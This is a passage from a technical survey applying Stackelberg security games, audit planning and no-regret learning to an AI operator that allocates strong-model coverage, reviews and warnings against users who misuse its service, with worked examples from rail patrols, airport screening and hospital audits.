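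In December 2025, Dibangoye and colleagues published a method for computing history-dependent plans without signals. It records what both players have earned in each situation that the attacker's responses so far could have produced. It discards a situation if another has the same future and both players have earned at least as much there, with one having earned more. This turns the game into a planning problem for the defender alone. That problem has a huge number of states, so the software samples some of them and estimates the rest from the nearest sample.

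They compared this method with a version that uses only the current state, on games of up to six stages.

| Game, six stages | Payoff using history | Time (seconds) | Payoff using current state | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0 | 0.03 | −2,000 | 0.03 |
| Centipede | 4.67 | 3.68 | 4.67 | 0.11 |
| Patrolling | 0 | 66.23 | 0 | 4.0 |
| MABC, a cooperative game | 5.93 | 208.6 | 5.93 | 0.59 |

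Using history made a very large difference in Match but none in the other games, including MABC, where it took 350 times as long. An operator should try the faster version without history first, then test on a shortened game whether history improves the result. Older methods that list every plan, or put all the plans into one programme, exceeded the ten-minute limit at two or three stages.

Six stages is still short. By the formula in the same paper, approximating an endless game to within 0.1 takes 44 stages when payoffs are at most 1 per stage and the discount factor is 0.9. The paper also gives an upper bound on the error from sampling, but the bound is loose. For six stages with the same payoffs and discount factor, it is about 30 times the largest distance from any situation to its nearest sample. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require that distance to be below about 0.003, on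 a scale where completely different situations are 2 apart.

Reinforcement learning, in which software improves a policy by trial and error, can handle games that are too large to list or whose transition probabilities are unknown, but its guarantees are much weaker. Kudo and Akimoto note that methods which adjust the defender's policy in small steps reach at best a local form of equilibrium, where the attacker may not be playing its best response. Another learning method they discuss uses the same operation as value iteration and has the same flaw. A defender trained against a weak attacker can therefore appear to improve steadily while remaining easy to beat.

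### Choosing a method and checking its answer

The published running times come from different computers and different games, so they give only a rough idea of what is practical.

| Method | Largest games timed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact programme, Vorobeychik and Singh | 6 states, 2 actions per player | 1,964 seconds on average |
| Restricted probabilities, Vorobeychik and Singh | 6 states, 2 actions per player | 25 seconds on average |
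| Value and policy iteration, Bucarey and colleagues | 452 states | Roughly 100 to 10,000 seconds across all sizes |
| Planning with history, Dibangoye and colleagues | 6 stages | 0.03 to 209 seconds |

Checking a plan is much easier than finding the best one. Once the defender's stationary policy is fixed, the attacker faces a single-agent planning problem, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. The operator can compute the attacker's best response and then its own payoff against that response. If this payoff is lower than the one calculated when the plan was produced, the original calculation was wrong.

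A plan can pass this check even if a better one exists. The operator should run the same check on the repeated one-stage plan, letting the attacker choose a new response to it, and keep whichever plan does better. The operator can also compute an upper limit on how well any plan could do by assuming that it controls both its own actions and the attacker's. If the plan comes close to that limit, further searching can improve it only slightly.

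The table matches features of a game to a method and gives a sign that the answer is wrong.

| Features of the game | Method | Sign of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Periods don't affect one another | One-stage linear programmes | Another target gives the attacker more than the predicted one |
| Opposed payoffs, equal discounting, visible state | Value iteration | The attacker's best response costs more than the computed value |
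| Attackers short-sighted or unable to affect the next state | Value or policy iteration | Losses rise when test attackers plan ahead |
| Fixed end, new announcement each period | Working backwards | Solving again from a later period gives a different plan |
| Few states, stationary commitment, patient attackers | Programme with restricted probabilities | The payoff jumps when the allowed probabilities change |
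| An existing stationary policy to improve | Policy iteration of Kudo and Akimoto | Different starting policies lead to very different payoffs |
| Few stages, signals possible | Linear programme for plans with signals | Test attackers gain by ignoring the signals |
| Few stages, threats that depend on history | Method of Dibangoye and colleagues | More samples change the plan or its payoff substantially |
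| Too many states to list, or unknown transitions | Reinforcement learning | A newly trained attacker does more damage than the old one |

The last check can only reveal a problem. If the new attacker does no more damage, the defender's policy may be sound, or the attacker may have learned badly. The operator should train several attackers with different methods and treat the worst damage any of them does as a lower bound on its worst-case loss.

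## Acting in real time within a budget

A user who asks about a drug dose expects an answer to start within a second or two, but finding a good multi-stage plan can take minutes or hours. The operator can do the slow work in advance, solve a simplified problem for each request, or improve only the part of the plan it is about to use.

### Looking up a plan computed in advance

The fastest approach is to solve the whole game offline and store the probabilities for every state. When a request arrives, the router looks up the current state and makes a random draw, which takes well under a millisecond. With four probabilities per state, the table takes about 6 megabytes for the earlier service with four groups of five similar tasks, but 112 gigabytes if all 20 tasks differ. The stored plan keeps any guarantee its solution method gave as long as the model is right, but it doesn't cover situations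 that the model left out.

Sheriff's officers have tried such a plan on the Los Angeles rail system, where stations had no ticket barriers and officers checked fares on trains and platforms. Earlier software gave each patrol a fixed sequence of checks. In four of five trials, an event such as an arrest interrupted the patrol, and the rest of the schedule was often useless because the officers had missed their train.

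*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) replaced the fixed sequence with a policy that chooses the patrol's next action based on its location and the time. Solving the game took less than an hour for each of four rail lines. Officers carried a phone that showed a schedule drawn from the policy. After a delay, they entered their location and the phone showed a new schedule starting from there.

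The game assumes that riders know the odds of a check and buy the $1.50 ticket only if the expected fine for evasion is higher. In simulations with six patrols on one line, 11% of riders evaded the fare when nothing delayed the patrols. With a 5% chance of delays, evasion rose to 74% if delayed officers abandoned their schedules and to 44% if they chose their remaining checks at random, but it barely rose if they followed the policy.

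The field test lasted 21 days in 2013. Pairs of officers followed the game's schedules on 11 days and schedules of uniformly random checks on 10, without knowing which type they had.

| Per 30 minutes of patrol | Game's schedules | Random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Evaders caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The last row, which follows from the other two, shows that the game's schedules caught more evaders almost entirely because they sent officers to busier places. Delle Fave and colleagues recognise that a simple rule of always choosing the busiest trains might have done as well for three weeks, although riders would eventually have learned to avoid those trains. They also point out that riders had too little time to learn the odds, so the test provides little evidence about deterrence.

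The test also did not measure the value of replanning, because officers could request a new schedule after a delay under both systems. But it showed that they needed to replan, since delays led to 18 updates in 855 minutes under the game's schedules, or about one every 48 minutes. Officers overrode the random schedules on eight of ten days because they expected to catch more evaders elsewhere, but they never overrode the game's schedules.

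To handle delays of unknown length, the rail planners generated many planning models with different delays, solved each one, tested every resulting policy against all the models, and used the policy with the best worst-case result. An AI operator could plan for outages of its strong model in the same way. But the rail planners could list every state in advance because trains follow a timetable, while an AI service may encounter new tools and new kinds of request. Attackers can also test their odds against it within hours.

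### Reacting to queues without lowering protection

Airport screening is closer to AI traffic because passengers arrive in unpredictable bursts. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains that an attacker can pose as a passenger and arrive at a busy time to reduce the chance of detection. In the game, the airport assigns each passenger to a team of screening devices according to risk level and flight. The teams differ in speed and in how well they detect each type of weapon.

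Early versions assumed that the airport knew how many passengers would arrive in each period. *Staying Ahead of the Game* (Mc Carthy, Vayanos and Tambe, 2017) computes offline a rule that adjusts each period's assignments in proportion to the number of passengers who have arrived. Applying the rule takes only a few multiplications. In simulations, a plan based on average arrivals ran into capacity limits in 98% of cases and needed improvised repairs, while the new rule miscalculated its overflow in 0.5%.

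Restricting the plan to such simple rules made it only slightly worse in the cases small enough to check. With two flights and two risk levels, the rule came within 0.8% of the best plan and took 0.26 seconds to compute instead of 70. With one more risk level, the exact problem was too large to fit in memory.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, went further by making a new decision for every passenger. They trained a neural network offline to make these decisions based on the current queues, the time and the passengers already screened, with the aim of keeping waiting times short. A separate limit on the expected damage from an attack applies to every passenger, however long the queues are, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a busy moment.

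If the network proposes an assignment that breaks the limit, the software mixes it with a stored safe assignment:

final assignment = *α* × proposed + (1 − *α*) × safe.

The software uses a simple formula to find the largest weight *α*, between 0 and 1, that it can give the network's proposal while still meeting the limit. The safe assignment gets the remaining weight. Suppose an AI service must send at least 62.5% of questions about medicines to its strong model. During a busy spell, the network proposes 40%, and the safe assignment is 80%. The software sets *α* to about 0.44, which makes the final share 62.5%.

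At the same level of risk, average delays were about 25% longer under the older hourly plan than under the new method, and twice as long in the new method's best case. Nearly all the advantage disappeared when arrivals were spread evenly, because the current queue is then little help in predicting what comes next. The simulations used real flight times, but the payoffs and detection rates were made up.

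The new method made screening faster but did not make it safer. An AI operator could divide the work the same way, using the game to set minimum coverage for each task and a fast controller to manage the queues above that minimum. However, airport passengers can wait in line for an hour, and AI users may not wait that long. If requests about medicines double when the strong model is already at capacity, the operator has to add capacity, delay answers, refuse some requests or let coverage fall below the minimum.

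### Spreading a budget over the day

When a budget has to last all day, the operator can replan by dividing what is left among the requests it still expects. Suppose staff can review 100 flagged questions about medicines a day, and the operator expects 20 flags an hour for ten hours, so it plans to review half of them. Instead, 40 flags an hour arrive for the first five hours, before the rate returns to 20. A review prevents the whole loss of 10.

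| How the operator sets the review rate | Rate in first five hours | Rate in last five hours | Loss if attacked in the weakest hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all flags until the budget is gone | 50% | 0 | 10.00 |
| Recalculated every hour from the original forecast | 50%, falling to 28% | 22% | 7.78 |
| Set once with a perfect forecast | 33% | 33% | 6.67 |

Recalculating takes almost no time or memory, but it can't recover reviews already used, and it no longer guarantees the best plan for the whole day.

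### Using warnings when audits run short

Yan and colleagues' method for hospitals warns some staff that their access may be investigated. It recalculates its plan at every alert, but the audits take place at the end of the day.

For each alert, the software sets the probabilities of four outcomes: a warning with an audit, a warning without an audit, an audit without a warning, and neither. It also divides the remaining budget among the types of alert. The audit probability for each type has to match that type's share of the budget, given the cost of an audit and the predicted number of remaining alerts.

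As in the one-stage game, the software solves one linear programme for each type of attack and keeps the best result. Each programme maximises the hospital's expected payoff from an attack of that type, less the expected loss from honest staff who quit after a warning. No other type may offer the attacker more. A warned attacker must also gain nothing by proceeding:

P(warning and audit) × payoff if audited + P(warning, no audit) × payoff if not audited ≤ 0.

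The study's payoffs for one type of alert, where the employee and patient share a surname, show why this helps. An attacker gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if someone does. The hospital loses 400 from a missed attack and gains 100 from catching one. An audit probability of one in six would deter the attacker, but suppose the hospital's budget allows only one in ten.

| Outcome for a suspicious request | Without warnings | With warnings |
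|---|---|---|
| Warning and audit | 0 | 10% |
| Warning, no audit | 0 | 50% |
| Audit, no warning | 10% | 0 |
| Neither | 90% | 40% |
| Attacker expects | 160 | 160 |
| Hospital expects | −350 | −160 |

The hospital audits only the requests it warns about, so it can audit one in six of them, which is just enough to make a warned attacker quit. It does no more audits than before, but attacks go ahead only in the 40% of cases without a warning, and the hospital's expected loss falls by more than half.

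Warnings also deter honest users. In the hospital's records, 18.6% of warned staff did not proceed. If the hospital loses 1 for each honest user deterred and expects 197 more such alerts that day, the warnings add about 22 to its loss. If it lost more than about 8.6 for each, the warnings would add more loss than they prevented, and the programme would stop sending them.

After deciding whether to warn, the software deducts from the budget the probability of an audit given that decision. In the example, this is one-sixth of an audit after a warning and nothing otherwise. Late in the day, when very few further alerts are forecast, the software spends the remaining budget too freely, and there may be none left to audit an attacker who waits until the end. Yan and colleagues therefore stop lowering the forecast once it falls below a set level, which slows the spending.

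They tested the method on records from 56 working days in 2017, forecasting alerts from 41 days at a time and testing on the next day. The records had seven types of alert and averaged about 460 alerts a day. When the hospital could audit 30, 50 or 70 alerts a day, warnings improved its expected payoff by 16%, 47% and 77% compared with real-time planning without warnings. These results assume that each honest user who quit reduced the hospital's payoff by 1, and that the hospital reserved 1% of its budget for repeated attempts. In the least favourable setting, the gain was 3%. Each decision took 0.06 seconds on a laptop, which would be fast enough for many AI requests.

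These gains are in payoffs calculated from one expert's estimates and don't show that fewer breaches occurred. The comparison also gave both methods the same remaining budget at each alert, so it didn't measure how each would have managed a whole day on its own. Without warnings, planning in real time did about as well as planning at the end of the day, which confirms that the gains came from the warnings.

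The method relies on knowing who received each warning, so it suits only settings where the operator can link repeated attempts to the same person. A hospital employee who backs out after a warning and tries again has revealed their identity, and the reserved budget covers an investigation. An anonymous user of an AI service could open new accounts until no warning appeared, which would take 2.5 attempts on average in the example. The attack would then face no audit, and the operator would lose 400, more than the 350 it would lose without warnings.

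### Improving only the part of the game reached

An operator can also store a rough plan for the whole game and use extra computing time to improve the part the game has reached. *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Ling and Brown, 2021) shows that this can make the overall result worse. An attacker who knows that the operator will recompute a later part responds to the new solution from the start, which undermines the operator's commitment to the original plan.

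In their first example, chance selects one of two branches with equal probability. The attacker sees which one and decides whether to leave or stay. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

| Branch | Attacker leaves | Attacker stays, stored plan | Attacker stays, new solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Right | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the stored plan, the attacker stays on the left and leaves on the right, so the defender expects 1.5. The new solution looks better for the defender by 1 on each branch. But the attacker would now lose by staying on the left and gain by staying on the right, so it reverses both choices and the defender expects only 0.5.

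Their second example shows that improvements can each be safe alone but harmful together. The attacker must choose whether to stay or leave before chance selects one of two identical branches. Leaving gives both players 0, and staying gives both 1 under the stored plan. A new solution for either branch changes the payoffs there to 2 for the defender and −1 for the attacker. If the defender improves only one branch, the attacker expects 0 from staying, the same as from leaving, so it can still be persuaded to stay, and the defender then expects 1.5. If the defender improves whichever branch it reaches, the attacker expects −1 from staying, so it leaves and the defender gets 0. Unlike the first problem, this one can occur in zero-sum games.

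Safe search prevents both problems by limiting how much a new solution may change the attacker's payoff. The software first finds the attacker's best response to the stored plan. It then calculates how much the attacker's payoff in each later part can change before that response changes, and stays within those limits when it solves the part it has reached. In the first example, the attacker must get at least 0 by staying on the left and at most 2 by staying on the right. The resulting plan is never worse for the defender than the stored one, but it may be worse than the best plan for the whole game.

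On large two-stage games, safe search raised the defender's average payoff from 1.38 to 1.87, and no search took more than 20 seconds. A solver working on the whole game reached only 1.41 after 1,000 seconds. The stored plan chose its second-stage actions at random, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The gains were small in a simplified poker game, where the stored plan was better. Loosening the limits helped at first, but loosening them too far gave a worse result than the stored plan.

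| Approach | Delay | Memory | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored plan | Under a millisecond | One entry per state | Any guarantee in situations the model leaves out |
| Replan at each alert | 0.06 seconds in the hospital study | A few dozen variables | The best plan for the whole day |
| Safe search | Up to 20 seconds in the two-stage games, 100 seconds or more in card games | Less than 5 gigabytes in a bidding game, against more than 50 for the whole game | The best plan for the whole game |

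Safe search is too slow to run on individual requests at these speeds, but an operator could run it between shifts or after an outage and load the result into the router as a new stored plan.

### Attacking the plan before using it

Like any other plan, a finished plan needs to be checked against the attacker's best response. If the game is too large to compute that response exactly, software can train an attacker by trial and error.

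*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) does this for teams that have more security alerts than they can investigate. The attacker is assumed to know which alerts are waiting, which ones the team has investigated, and the team's policy, but not the team's next random choice. The software keeps a list of policies for each side. It finds each side's best mixture of the listed policies, trains a new policy for each side against the other's mixture, adds both to the lists, and repeats. In tests on fraud and network intrusion, the resulting defence did better than the alternatives, and in nearly all cases it still did better when some assumptions about the attacker were wrong.

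An operator that replans during the day has to test the whole procedure, including the replanning. Ling and Brown do this by applying their search to every part of the game and then computing the attacker's best response to the combined result. In their second example, testing either branch alone would show an improvement from 1 to 1.5, while testing the whole procedure would reveal the drop to 0.

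The comparison with the repeated one-stage plan should use the same recorded traffic and the same budget, with a newly trained attacker for each plan.

The result can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In the review-budget example, an attacker who picks an hour at random causes an average loss of 7.50 if the operator reviews half of all flags until the budget runs out, and 6.94 if it recalculates every hour. The difference is only 0.56, but it grows to 2.22 against an attacker who can tell when the budget is low. A test that used only the uninformed attacker would make hourly recalculation seem hardly worthwhile.

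The operator should also vary the attackers' patience, which it can do by testing attackers who consider only the current hour, the next few hours, or the whole day. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) provides a way to plan against attackers who look only a few moves ahead. Since the operator rarely knows how patient its attackers are, it should prefer a plan that does reasonably well against all of them to one that is excellent against a single type.

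### Signs of failure and what to fall back on

If the budget regularly runs out early, either the forecast is too low or someone is sending decoys. Attacks may then cluster in the unprotected hours, but the operator could easily miss this because it has stopped reviewing requests. It should save a few reviews for random checks late in the day and compare the results with the morning's.

Allocations that swing back and forth suggest that the plan reacts too strongly to recent attacks. In the three-task example, suppose the operator moves all its capacity to either medicines or code, depending on which was attacked last. Attackers who notice will strike the other task each time, and the loss will alternate between 10 and 6. The average loss will be 8, more than twice the 3.75 under the fixed one-stage plan. Limiting how far coverage can move in an hour reduces the swings.

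Missed deadlines are dangerous if the router sends a request to the weak model whenever the planning software is late. If this happens to a random 5% of medicines questions, coverage falls from 0.625 to 0.59 and the loss rises only to 4.06. But an attacker who can delay the software by flooding the service can get the weak model every time, which raises the loss to 10.

The best fallback is usually a stored one-stage plan, with a version for each possible level of remaining capacity. If half the strong model's capacity remains, the plan for the three-task example covers 44% of medicines questions and 6% of code, and limits the expected loss to 5.63. Ten such plans for three tasks need only 30 numbers, so every router can store them all and switch to the right one without waiting for another computer.

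The service should switch to the fallback automatically when the planning software misses its deadline or spending gets too far ahead of schedule. The fallback should keep the minimum protection for the most dangerous tasks and any penalties already in force, or attackers could escape a ban by causing an overload. Before launch, the operator should have its test attackers try to trigger the fallback and then attack the service while the fallback is running.

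## Learning payoffs and attacker behaviour during operation

Every plan described so far depends on payoffs the operator estimated before launch. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) warn in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that an algorithm for computing the defender's plan "can only be as good as the game it receives as input". An AI operator's first estimates are rough, and the true values change as the service runs. How to learn attackers' behaviour from small samples, such as jailbreak logs, is one of the open problems that Kim and colleagues list.

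Ordinary trial and error works poorly here because the defender sees only the attacks that its own plan provokes. Under the best plan in the three-task example, attackers expect 3.75 from medicines or code and 2 from email, so nobody attacks email. The logs would look the same if attackers expected 0.5 or 3.5 from email. If they expected 4, they would all switch to email immediately.

Replaying old attacks against a new plan can also mislead. Suppose the operator has been switching all its capacity between medicines and code, and attackers have always struck whichever task was uncovered. Half the attacks in the log are on medicines and half on code. In a replay, covering only medicines cuts the average loss to 3, because it stops half the attacks and loses 6 on each of the others. In reality, the attackers would all have moved to code, and the average loss would have been 6.

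Each attack still reveals that the chosen target was at least as attractive as the others under the coverage at the time. Suppose the operator splits its coverage equally between medicines and code. Attackers expect 5 from medicines and 3 from code, so they strike medicines, which shows that medicines need at least half the coverage. At 75% for medicines, they switch to code, so the right share lies between 50% and 75%. With seven such tests, each halving the range, the operator can find the share to within one percentage point without learning the values 10 and 6.

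The search stays manageable with more tasks. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a method in which the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, while the best earlier method needed a number proportional to the cube of the number of targets. But the new method assumes a single kind of attacker with fixed preferences.

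### Learning against several types of attacker

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption. Its model has *n* targets and *k* types of attacker, and the defender knows the payoffs of every type but not which type will come next. The sequence of attackers can follow any pattern, as long as it doesn't depend on the defender's choices. Each round is a one-stage security game against a single attacker.

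They judge the defender by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed plan in hindsight. The comparison uses the same sequence of attackers but lets each one respond to the fixed plan, which avoids the mistake in the replayed log. A method is "no-regret" if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A defender using such a method can still have a large total loss if the best fixed plan does too.

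Suppose one type of attacker wants to do harm and values medicines, code and email at 10, 6 and 2, the same values the operator gives them. Another type mostly wants code and values the three at 4, 8 and 2. Only two plans are worth considering.

| Coverage (medicines / code) | Loss from harm-seekers | Loss from code-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 / 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.333 / 0.667 | 6.67 | 2.00 |

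The second plan is better if fewer than 37.5% of attackers are harm-seekers. No plan in between beats both, because the operator's average loss changes linearly until one type switches targets. Balcan and colleagues use the same property in larger games. To reduce an infinite number of plans to a finite list, they divide the plans into regions within which no type changes its target, and keep only the corners of those regions, or points very close to them.

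The algorithm then gives each plan on the list a probability based on how well that plan would have done in earlier rounds, draws one, and commits to it for the round. Announcing the average of the plans would work less well, because attackers would respond to the average instead of to the plan drawn.

If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, it can work out how every plan on the list would have done, but often it sees only the target. An operator that covers 70% of medicines questions and 30% of coding requests would see both harm-seekers and code-seekers attack code, and would learn nothing about the mix of types. At 50% each, harm-seekers attack medicines and code-seekers attack code, so the target reveals the type. When the defender sees only targets, the algorithm therefore uses a few rounds in each block of time to try plans that help separate the types. It has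 to watch only one chosen target in each of these rounds, which suits an operator with few investigators.

The list of attacker types has to be reasonably complete. Balcan and colleagues construct a game with three targets in which the number of possible types doubles every round. Each new attacker halves the range of plans that would have worked against every attacker so far, and the defender can only guess which half will remain. The defender loses half a point per round on average, although one fixed plan would have lost nothing.

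### How many rounds the guarantee takes

With payoffs between −1 and 1, Balcan and colleagues prove that total regret over *T* rounds is at most of order √(*T* *n*² *k* log *nk*) if the defender learns the attackers' types, and *T*^(2/3) *nk* log^(1/3)(*nk*) if it sees only which targets are attacked. Both bounds omit a constant factor. If it were 1, about 49,000 rounds would be enough to bring average regret down to 0.05 for a service with three tasks and five attacker types when it learns the types, and about 73 million when it doesn't.

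*Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a regret bound with no hidden constant for a defender that learns the types. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the defender can compute the best plan against any known mix of types, average regret over *T* rounds with *k* types is at most 2√(*k*/*T*). On the three-task example's scale of 0 to 10, the bound is 20√(*k*/*T*), which falls to 0.5 after 8,000 rounds with five types.

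An operator may not have that long before its models change. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The table shows what the bound guarantees within 60 days.

| What counts as a round | Rounds in 60 days | Most that average regret can be |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 60 | 5.8 |
| One hour | 1,440 | 1.2 |
| One attack, at 50 attacks a day | 3,000 | 0.8 |

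The model requires attackers to know the current plan. This is a problem for treating every attack as a round, which otherwise looks best, because attackers can't learn a new plan between two prompts. If they need a day to learn one, the guarantee is useless, since the fixed zero-sum plan already limits the loss itself to 3.75. Balcan and colleagues suggest a "lazy" learning algorithm that keeps each plan for about √*T* rounds on average, or roughly 55 rounds out of 3,000, which gives attackers time to learn it. These are worst-case bounds, so an operator may well learn faster, but it can't rely on that.

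### What later work improved

When a defender sees only how attackers respond, the total regret of earlier learning methods grew as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, so halving average regret took eight times as many rounds. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) reduced this growth to about √*T* in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, so halving average regret takes only four times as many rounds. Their method also lets the defender use information that arrives before each round, such as the time of day.

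In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes change every round. The defender sees only the combined result of all the attacks, but its regret still grows no faster than √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

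All these defenders know the payoffs of every type in advance. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) call this unreasonable in practice, because a security agency would have to know the preferences of every possible attacker. If the defender doesn't know the payoffs and sees only what attackers do, the worst-case regret grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the payoffs down. With 32-bit numbers it is of order 2⁶⁴. In their proof, the one useful plan lies in a tiny region and attackers respond identically everywhere else, so the defender can't tell from those responses where to look. This result covers Stackelberg games in general, and real security games may be easier. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, regret again grows as about √*T*. Investigating some attackers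 closely enough to classify them may therefore be more useful to an AI operator than logging many more attacks.

*No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) adds a state that carries over between stages, which none of these methods handles. In its example, park rangers have a yearly patrol budget and don't know which animals poachers want most. The algorithm tracks all the preferences that fit the poachers' choices so far. It plans patrols by working backwards through the year, using whichever of these preferences would be best for the rangers. If the poachers' behaviour then doesn't fit those preferences, the algorithm rules out those preferences and all similar ones.

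The regret bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because the poachers' preferences are the same in every state and they never look ahead. What the rangers learn in March therefore also applies in October. In the earlier coding-tool example, preferences would change between states if a compromised tool made code more attractive to attackers, and the bound would no longer hold. The bound gets much worse as the number of features needed to describe the preferences grows. With four features, halving average regret takes 16 times as many episodes, and with ten it takes 1,024 times as many. In tests lasting 20 or 30 episodes, the method earned higher payoffs than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adding states did not noticeably increase its regret.

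| Work | What the defender knows or sees | Growth of total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues, 2015 | Payoffs known, type seen | √*T* |
| Balcan and colleagues, 2015 | Payoffs known, only target seen | *T*^(2/3) |
| Balcan and colleagues, 2025 | Payoffs known, only response seen | About √*T* |
| Chen and colleagues | Payoffs known, only combined result seen | √*T* |
| Bollini and colleagues | Payoffs unknown, type seen | About √*T* |
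| Bollini and colleagues | Payoffs unknown, only response seen | Exponential in payoff bits |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Four unknown preference weights, changing state | *T*^(3/4) |

### Measuring rare failures

The operator also has to learn its own losses, which depend on how often each model fails. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests and a second model does so twice. If each dangerous answer causes a loss of 5,000, the expected loss per request is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

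To tell the two apart, the operator can use a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and detects this one 80% of the time. The number of outputs it has to check for each model is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates. This comes to about 235,000 outputs per model, or 3,900 a day for 60 days. At a minute per output, checking both models would take one person about four years of full-time work. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 outputs per model, so an operator can learn about common failures in days and may never learn about rare ones before it replaces the model.

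Automatic checking helps only if people confirm the results. Suppose a checker catches 90% of dangerous answers but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Most flags are then false, and comparing the two models by their flags alone takes about 2.2 million outputs from each. If people review every flag, about 260,000 outputs per model are enough, and they read only about 300 of those. This assumes that the checker misses the same share of both models' dangerous answers.

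Ordinary traffic shows only how often the AI models fail by accident, and attackers change their requests when they see what works. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models of attackers for fitting past attacks without allowing for how attackers adapt after a success or failure.

### Attackers who mislead the learner

Attackers can also mislead a learning operator on purpose, as in the earlier example of a week of attacks on email. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) says that many learning algorithms assume attackers respond truthfully, and calls this assumption overoptimistic.

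A patient attacker can easily mislead the seven-test search. In the first test, with coverage split equally, it attacks code and gains 3, although medicines would have given it 5. The operator concludes that medicines need no more than half the coverage and never tests a higher share. Once the search settles, the attacker gains 5 per round from medicines instead of 3.75, an extra 1.25 per round in return for the 2 it gave up in the first test.

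Attackers can also gain by staying quiet. If they leave medicines alone for a month before a new model comes out, an operator that sets protection by counting attacks may cut protection for medicines just before the release.

A defender that learns can end up as the follower. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that an opponent who repeats the same mixed strategy every round can lead a no-regret learner to its best response, and so get a leader's payoff. Suppose the code-seekers agree to aim slightly more than 37.5% of their attacks at medicines and the rest at code. An operator that learns only from the frequency of attacks sees more expected damage in medicines and moves all its coverage there. The attackers then gain almost 5 per attack, compared with 2.67 if the operator had committed to its best plan against them, and the operator loses about 3.75 instead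 of 2. If the game were zero-sum, the attackers would gain nothing by leading, because they would expect 3.75 whichever side led.

The main remedy is to learn more slowly. Haghtalab and colleagues model an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but has a discount factor γ below 1, perhaps because it may lose its account at any time. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the defender waits *D* rounds before acting on what it sees, the attacker can gain at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) by misleading it. In the example above, a delay of 18 rounds makes the lie unprofitable if γ is 0.9, but the delay has to be 412 rounds if γ is 0.99.

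To keep the possible gain from any lie below a chosen amount ε, they set the delay to

*D* = log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (1 − γ), rounded up.

For ε = 0.01, this delay is 70 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 922 rounds if γ is 0.99. Seven tests in a row, each followed by this delay, would take 490 or 6,454 rounds. If a round lasts an hour, that is about three weeks or nine months, and the operator would probably have replaced its models within nine months.

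The defender can still do well while it waits. The method of Haghtalab and colleagues runs one test at the start of each batch of rounds and uses the best plan found so far for the rest. It also leaves a small margin around each conclusion, because attackers may still mislead the defender slightly. Total regret then grows roughly as *n*(log *T* + 1/(1 − γ)), ignoring some logarithmic factors. Running *D* copies of a learning algorithm in turn is a cruder approach and can multiply the regret by *D*. If the operator doesn't know how patient its attackers are, it can run searches with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine their results, but this increases regret.

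Delay also slows the response to real changes. An operator can limit this harm by delaying only changes in coverage. It should still fix a newly discovered flaw immediately, since attackers rarely gain by revealing a flaw that the operator then repairs.

Slower learning can't help much against attackers who can keep lying. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a different game, in which a leader sets incentives for a follower whose preferences it doesn't know. The follower has a budget for deviating from its best short-term response. With no budget, the leader's regret grows only as log *T*. A larger budget raises the regret in proportion, up to order *T*, and no learning rule in the class studied can do better in the worst case. If the same holds in security games, penalising deception, for example by closing accounts or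 charging for blocked requests, may help more than a better learning algorithm. In one case, a little manipulation helped the leader because it cancelled out a bias in the leader's own estimates.

The operator can also limit how much it changes the plan in response to what it learns. In the three-task example, it could always cover at least 50% of medicines questions and 25% of coding requests, and use what it learns only to allocate the last 25%. Whatever attackers lead it to believe, the expected loss per attack can't exceed 5. If they really are seeking code, the operator can put the remaining capacity on coding requests and lose 3 instead of 3.75.

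### When the best plan moves

Low regret does not guarantee low losses if no fixed plan stays good for long. Suppose an attack on uncovered code causes a loss of 4 in the first half of the year and 12 in the second, and attackers gain what the operator loses. With the best fixed plan, the operator covers 45% of medicines questions and 55% of coding requests, and loses 5.45 per attack all year. An operator that used the best plan for each half would lose 2.86 per attack in the first half and 5.45 in the second, an average of 4.16. A learner that only matched the best fixed plan would have no regret but would lose 31% more than that operator.

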